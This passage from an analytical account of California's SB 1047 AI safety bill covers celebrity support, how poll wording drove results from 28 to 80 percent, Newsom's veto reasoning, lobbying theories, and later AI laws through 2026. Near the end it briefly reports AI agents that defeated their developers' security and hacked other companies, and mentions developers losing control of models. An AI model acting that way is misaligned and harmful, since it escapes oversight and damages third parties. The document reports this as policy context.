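More than 125 people in the entertainment industry signed the artists' letter of 24 September. Besides the actors, they included the producer Shonda Rhimes, the directors J.J. Abrams and Ava DuVernay, and SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024). The signatories thanked Newsom for recently signing two bills on digital copies of performers, told him that SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone", and reminded him that they had voted for him.

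Performers backed SB 1047, though it would not have protected their jobs or likenesses, partly because of the 2023 actors' strike. The strike lasted 118 days, and AI was perhaps the hardest issue to settle. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill* quotes Jason George, an actor who had helped negotiate for the union, as saying the strike had made members "acutely aware" of how much AI would change. The union was following 18 other AI bills that year, mostly about replicas, deepfakes and copyright. SB 1047 was the first it had backed that did not directly concern its own industry.

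Some supporters also acted out of distrust of the companies, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The comedian Adam Conover said in a video that much of the talk of a "robot uprising" was marketing, but that the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks. Nunes saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable.

Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was sceptical of the bill, thought this discredited the alliance. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred actors who knew little about catastrophic risk and simply liked anything that "hurts AI". That is fair to some of them, including Conover, but not to the whole group. An anonymous source in touch with the signatories told The Verge that one of them had written the joint letter. Sean Astin also sent Newsom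 a detailed letter, arguing that no other bill dealt with the largest models. Newsom had to judge the safeguard itself, which could be good even if some people supported it for poor reasons.

Newsom also had personal reasons to listen to this group. Several signatories had campaigned for him in the 2021 recall election, and Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign.

To show wider support, the sponsors reported that over 4,000 supporters had called the governor's office in September and that over 7,000 people had signed a petition organised by Accountable Tech, an advocacy group. Both figures come from the campaign and measure how well it could mobilise people who already agreed with it. The sponsors' list of allies also included the Service Employees International Union, the state's labour federation and a few technology firms, among them Notion and Magic. The firms' support is some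 evidence against the opponents' portrayal of start-ups as uniformly afraid of the bill. The list also counted "77% of California voters" as allies, although that figure was a poll result and not a count of people who had joined the campaign.

### How the polls got such different answers

Pollsters found anything from 28 to 80 percent support for the bill within five months. Most of that spread came from the questions.

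The lowest figure for support comes from a survey that the California Chamber of Commerce promoted in late August, just before the final votes. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt 2024) reported that 28 percent of likely voters supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it. Rosenblatt's memo named no client, but when The American Prospect asked about the survey question, the Chamber defended it, saying that the wording came from the bill.

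Respondents had read that the bill would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", that "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that such rules could drive jobs out of California. The question contained no argument for the bill, did not mention safety, and left out the cost thresholds that would have exempted most start-ups. The previous question had primed them further with the claim that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. Rosenblatt's firm, Bold Decision, ran the poll from 9 to 12 August, and Wiener had already removed the proposed agency by the time the Chamber promoted the results.

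Wiener called one poll question about the bill the most "manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen, meaning it was written to sway opinion rather than measure it. But his allies had commissioned questions that pushed respondents toward support. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm paid for, found 77 percent support in May. The pollster described an unnamed proposal under which companies would test for "safety risks" and add "reasonable safeguards" if a model could shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons. Respondents heard nothing about costs or opponents' arguments.

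In September Economic Security Project Action, the sister organisation of another sponsor, commissioned a national poll. Its *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) presented the result as similar to the Binder survey's. A similar result was to be expected, because YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) described the bill in almost the same words. The respondents were voters from across the country, most of whom could not vote for or against Newsom.

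Another problem with the headline figure of 80 percent is that it comes from a question that did not offer "not sure" as an answer. YouGov first asked about support for the bill with that option, and 78 percent supported it, 12 percent opposed it and 10 percent were unsure. It then asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill without that option, and 80 percent chose signing and 20 percent rejecting. Support rose by two points and opposition by eight, which suggests that most of the undecided leaned against the bill.

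AIPI's polls included arguments from both sides. In AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), from July, 59 percent of Californians supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it. However, the question didn't present the opponents' case at its strongest, because it had them accusing supporters of "fear mongering". AIPI found 65 percent support in early August and 70 percent later that month.

After criticism of this earlier polling, AIPI wrote its September questions with Ball. The main question listed the bill's audits, its new state board and the attorney general's power to sue. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies, followed by the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported that 62 percent of voters supported the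 bill and 25 percent opposed it. This poll is the best single measure of opinion on the bill because a sceptic helped write the questions.

| Poll (2024) | Who commissioned, ran or promoted it | Who answered | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, 18–22 May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 800 likely California voters | 77% | not given |
| AIPI, 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% |
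| AIPI, 4–5 August | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | 65% | 25% |
| Rosenblatt, 9–12 August | Promoted by the California Chamber; client not named | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% |
| YouGov, 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered US voters | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI, 13–14 September | AIPI, with questions co-written by Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% |

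Even in the September poll, support was weaker when AIPI named prominent people and groups on each side, including Musk and the state legislature for the bill and Pelosi and Breed against it. On that question, 48 percent sided with the supporters and 33 percent with the critics.

The polls also seem to disagree about who should regulate AI, but here the questions differed in substance. Rosenblatt found that 51 percent thought AI policy was best handled federally and 25 percent preferred the state. AIPI and Ball asked what should happen if Congress did not act, and 47 percent wanted California to take the lead, while 34 percent would still leave it to the federal government. A voter could easily prefer a federal law but want a state law if there is none.

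Together, the polls make it very likely that more Californians favoured the bill than opposed it after hearing a fair summary of both sides. They do not show that many voters had an opinion before a pollster described the bill to them. When AIPI asked in July what Newsom should do if the bill passed, 52 percent said he should sign it, 14 percent said he should veto it, and 34 percent were not sure.

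There is also little sign that a veto would have cost Newsom votes. In AIPI's July poll, 47 percent of respondents said their state representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote, 38 percent said it would make them more likely to vote for that person, and 16 percent said less likely. People also tend to overstate how much a single issue will sway their vote when they have just answered a dozen questions about it. AIPI itself acknowledged that AI mattered less to voters than other political issues, so Newsom was fairly free to veto a bill that most of them supported.

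## What did Newsom say before the veto, and did the lobbying sway him?

Newsom publicly warned against over-regulating AI on 29 May 2024, ten weeks before the first known letter to him about SB 1047. The bill's opponents were therefore writing to a governor who already shared some of their worries, which makes it harder to tell whether they swayed him.

### The summit in May

He gave the warning at a San Francisco summit on generative AI that the state convened with Stanford and UC Berkeley, according to *Governor Newsom convenes GenAI leaders for landmark summit* (Governor of California, 2024). "If we over-regulate, if we overindulge, if we chase the shiny object," he said, California could end up in "a perilous position". The California Chamber's quotation in September seems to come from this speech. If so, the event was in San Francisco, not Berkeley.

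Newsom did not dismiss the case for regulation. He said that when the inventors of a technology ask the government to regulate them, "that's a different environment". He deflected a question about the safety-testing bill, White (2024) reported for Politico in *Gavin Newsom warns against perils of over-regulating AI*.

Courthouse News' *California governor holds 'fireside chat' about AI* describes a conversation that Newsom moderated between Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Li criticised a bill that would regulate AI by model size, because she feared it would hurt smaller developers and protect large companies. The article does not name the bill, but it was very likely SB 1047. She also called the idea of human extinction more science fiction than reality. Four months later, Newsom gave the bill's reliance on size as a central reason for his veto, and on the same day he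 announced that Li and Chayes would help lead his expert group on AI.

### What he said at Dreamforce

Newsom first explained his thinking about SB 1047 in public on 17 September, eight days after the legislature presented it to him. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, interviewed him on stage at Dreamforce, the company's annual conference, in San Francisco. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom Fireside Chat with Salesforce Chair & CEO Marc Benioff* (2024) gives the scheduled time as 3 p.m.

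Newsom worried about the bill's "outsized impact" and its "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024). He wanted to separate demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones, and said, "I can't solve for everything." Bloomberg quoted him as saying of AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." But he was less alarmed than many of the bill's opponents. He hinted that people had overstated how quickly the bill would disrupt the industry, and thought the damage would come from signing the wrong bills over several years.

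Newsom joked that SB 1047 had "created its own weather system" and doubted that many people had read it, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's report, carried in Government Technology as *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*. He said of the worry about open source, "I'm processing that."

Newsom told the Los Angeles Times at the same conference that he had not made up his mind. He said it was one of those rare bills where the outcome "depends on who the last person was on the call" and how persuasive they were. *Newsom signs bills to protect performers and fight deepfakes* (Lee, 2024) dates the interview to 17 September. The remark can look later than it was because the newspaper repeated it after the veto, in *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, and placed it only "days before" his decision. Newsom also described watching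 two leaders in the field, whom he didn't name, argue about the bill backstage, one absolutely for signing and the other absolutely against.

### The AI bills he signed that month

Newsom signed three bills against election deepfakes on stage with Benioff, and admitted that signing them there was a bit of a "stunt". The same day, at the actors' union's headquarters in Los Angeles, he signed two bills on digital replicas of performers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Newsom signs bills offering AI protections for actors* (2024). He called all five bills "surgical", in contrast to SB 1047.

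He signed three more on 19 September, on sexually explicit deepfakes and on labelling AI-generated content. By the day of the veto, his office counted 17 AI bills signed within 30 days, although *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Governor of California, 2024) lists 18. Most dealt with harms that people had already suffered, such as fake pornography, or with narrow matters such as school curricula. The closest to SB 1047 was SB 896, which he signed on the day of the veto. It requires the state's emergency services office, not developers, to analyse how generative AI might threaten critical infrastructure.

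### The veto message and the opponents' letters

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) made two main objections. First, he argued that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, when smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". Second, he objected that the bill didn't consider whether people deployed a system in high-risk settings, let it make critical decisions or gave it sensitive data. As a result, he wrote, strict standards would apply "to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

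Instead of SB 1047, Newsom asked for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about where AI's capabilities were heading. But he accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote, "Safety protocols must be adopted."

Newsom shared the opponents' concern for the state's industry and began his argument by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. His demand for evidence resembles Lofgren's complaint that the science of testing was immature. After the veto, Lofgren again called for rules based on "empirical data", in a statement quoted in KQED's *California Blinks*.

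Newsom's point about smaller models is closest to the California Chamber's letter of 6 September. His point about use partly resembles the coalition letter that the R Street Institute published. But the coalition wanted the state to punish people who misuse AI, whereas Newsom seems to favor stricter rules for risky uses before any misuse occurs.

Newsom rejected the main argument of OpenAI's letter, which Lofgren and Eshoo had also made, that states should leave AI safety regulation to the federal government. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, especially if Congress failed to act. He also disagreed with anyone who thought there was "no problem here to solve". This set him apart from the coalition, which had called the harms entirely theoretical.

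Newsom's veto message didn't mention open source, start-ups or companies leaving California, which were among the opponents' favourite arguments. The omission of open source is odd, since it had been his most specific worry at Dreamforce twelve days earlier. Perhaps Wiener's allies had reassured him, or he thought the argument about size was easier to defend in public.

His first objection was valid, because the bill's cost threshold would have excluded cheap but dangerous models. But fixing this would have meant covering more developers, which most of the bill's opponents would have fought.

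The second objection was a weaker argument against SB 1047. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous if it is sold as a homework assistant. Rules about sensitive data and important decisions help prevent discrimination and privacy breaches, which the bill was not meant to prevent.

Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from his office, he called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He also said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to amend the bill, and told KQED that Newsom's office had not engaged with his as the bill moved through the legislature.

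Newsom also drew criticism for choosing Li, Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to help develop "guardrails" for AI. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, called it "ironic" to give that job to outspoken opponents of the bill, Politico reported in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). Li replied that if leaders of start-ups and universities had a conflict of interest, so did the large technology companies, which had always had the most influence.

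### Persuasion, or a view he already held?

The best evidence that lobbying could have changed the outcome is Newsom's remark about the last person on the call. The remark fits his account of the backstage debate, and he still called himself undecided after nearly all the opponents' letters had arrived. But politicians often claim to be undecided about a bill that divides their supporters, and there is no public account of a letter or call that changed his mind.

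Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested to KQED that the lobbying may have influenced Newsom more through the number of objections than through their content. Few people in Sacramento could predict the bill's effects on the industry, he said, and with so many companies calling it dangerous, a veto may have seemed safer.

There is stronger evidence that Newsom's view was already settled. He expressed concern about California's lead in much the same words in May, at Dreamforce and in the veto message. In 2023 he vetoed a bill that would have required a human operator in heavy driverless trucks, and he vetoed a second attempt the day before he rejected SB 1047. Jim Wunderman, whose Bay Area Council had signed the coalition letter, told Politico that Newsom had "tried really hard to be pro-tech". Politico called the SB 1047 veto one of his least surprising moves of the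 year.

Newsom did not always side with the industry. In the month he vetoed SB 1047, he signed SB 976, which limits "addictive feeds" for children on social media. Chamber of Progress and NetChoice had opposed SB 976 and had also asked him to veto SB 1047. Dee Dee Myers, who ran his office of business and economic development, told the Los Angeles Times that he wanted "smart regulations" and that nobody elsewhere would accuse California of failing to regulate.

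Newsom also vetoed bills often. SB 1047 is number 62 in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), which covers only Senate bills, and he vetoed at least seven others on the same day. On 20 September he had vetoed SB 892, which would have set standards for the state's purchases of automated decision systems. He said the budget had no money for it, a reason he often gave legislators. He did not give that reason for SB 1047, which makes its veto harder to explain as routine. Even so, he vetoed so many bills that it does not take an extraordinary lobbying campaign to explain this veto.

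Newsom already held this view, but lobbying by the bill's opponents may have made him more confident in it. He had also known technology industry leaders for decades, and they may have been the source of some of what he believed in May.

### Friends, donors and tax revenue

The Los Angeles Times reported that Benioff is godfather to Newsom's oldest child and that the Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin attended Newsom's wedding in 2008. It also counted more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall. They included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Ron Conway.

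Several of the bill's supporters thought such connections led to the veto. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributes the veto to an industry pressure campaign. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* names Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist for Andreessen Horowitz. Politico reported that opponents had hired leading lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to the governor.

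These connections show that opponents could reach Newsom, but not what they told him or whether they swayed him. The bill also had supporters with access and money, including J.J. Abrams, and Conway had backed Wiener as well as Newsom in the past. There is no record of Benioff asking for a veto. Newsom's spokesman, Bob Salladay, said the governor "rejects the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry" and pointed to the AI bills Newsom had just signed.

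Another explanation concerns the state budget. California relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, whose earnings rise and fall with technology shares. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico that Newsom was unlikely to defy the industry behind the largest swings in that revenue, especially with so much local opposition to the bill. This is somewhat plausible because Newsom cited a $44.9 billion shortfall in other vetoes that year.

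Newsom had long described the industry as a vital source of tax revenue, so protecting that revenue is a credible motive. But that motive would apply to almost any bill that technology companies disliked, including SB 976, which he signed. He did not mention taxes in the veto message, and Salladay did not address them directly in his reply, saying only that California could protect the public and encourage innovation at the same time.

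### Presidential ambition and Pelosi

Catie Stewart, a political consultant who had worked for Wiener, thought Newsom had presidential ambitions. She told Politico that angering technology donors would be "a scary thing" for someone who might run for president within four to eight years. Kousser also thought Newsom considered how voters would judge him later, but believed this gave him a reason to want to be on the right side of history. Newsom's office responded with the same general statement about the industry and did not discuss a presidential campaign.

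Ambition could have led Newsom to sign the bill or to veto it. Donors might have punished him for signing, but most Californians favoured the bill when pollsters described it, and a future catastrophe would have made the veto look terrible. NBC News described him in *Gavin Newsom takes a populist turn on AI* as having largely protected the industry's interests before he changed course ahead of a possible run in 2028. If ambition can explain both the veto and the change of course, it is harder to test as a theory and does not explain much about the veto.

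The case for Pelosi's influence is based on her friendship with Newsom and on timing. Politico described her as close to him and reported that she praised him on X less than an hour after the veto. It also wrote that many people saw her opposition as an attempt to undercut Wiener, an explanation she had already rejected. No source reports a private conversation between her and Newsom about the bill, and his office did not address the theory in its reply to Politico.

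Whether or not Pelosi ever called Newsom, her public opposition probably made a veto politically easier. With her and eight other House Democrats against the bill, he could veto it without appearing to side with companies against his party.

### What he signed later

Newsom's expert group published its report in June 2025. The group warned that AI could cause "irreversible harms" without proper safeguards, according to Semafor's *California governor Gavin Newsom seeks AI guardrails* (2025). Olle had doubted that anything meaningful would come of the group, but Wiener's next bill, SB 53, built on its recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

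Under SB 53, some developers must publish their safety protocols, and the state collects reports of serious safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers and begins preparations for CalCompute (Politico, *Newsom suggests he will sign major California AI bill*, 2025). SB 53 omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement and mandatory outside audits. The politics also differed, because Anthropic supported SB 53 and the other major AI companies did not publicly oppose it.

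Five days before signing SB 53, Newsom told an audience in New York that a bill on his desk struck the right balance. "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025). He didn't name the bill, but SB 53 fits the description.

Newsom's signing of SB 53 suggests he was sincere in 2024 when he wrote that California could act without Congress. It also raises doubts about his other objections to SB 1047 because, like that bill, SB 53 focuses on the developers of the most advanced models rather than on high-risk uses. He may have accepted that approach because the duties were lighter, his own experts had recommended much of the law, or the companies no longer objected. All three changed at once, so his signing the bill doesn't show which mattered.

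On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI, a subject SB 53 had avoided. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, which must open by 2029. SB 1047 would have forced developers to hire an auditor every year, whereas these laws mainly govern who may do such work. OpenAI supported both. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would have its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Newsom was therefore willing to sign laws that a trade association opposed, though this time a leading AI company supported them.

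Nine days later, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) went further by directing state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, whether the law should require a "kill switch" for the most advanced models and place independent inspectors inside AI companies. The agencies also had to consider independent checks on the companies' safety plans and a wider duty to report incidents in which developers lose control of a model. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) called this a "change of tune", since Newsom had vetoed some of these measures in 2024. The order did not, however, impose any of the measures on developers.

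Newsom justified the order by citing apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI, and AI agents that had defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies. This fits the distinction he drew at Dreamforce between demonstrable and hypothetical risks, and is some evidence that he meant it. But by September 2026 the public was alarmed and several industry leaders were calling for a slowdown, so a governor who followed his voters or his donors might have issued the same order. In 2024 he had to decide whether to sign a safety law that most of the leading AI companies opposed, and he did not face that choice in any of these later cases.
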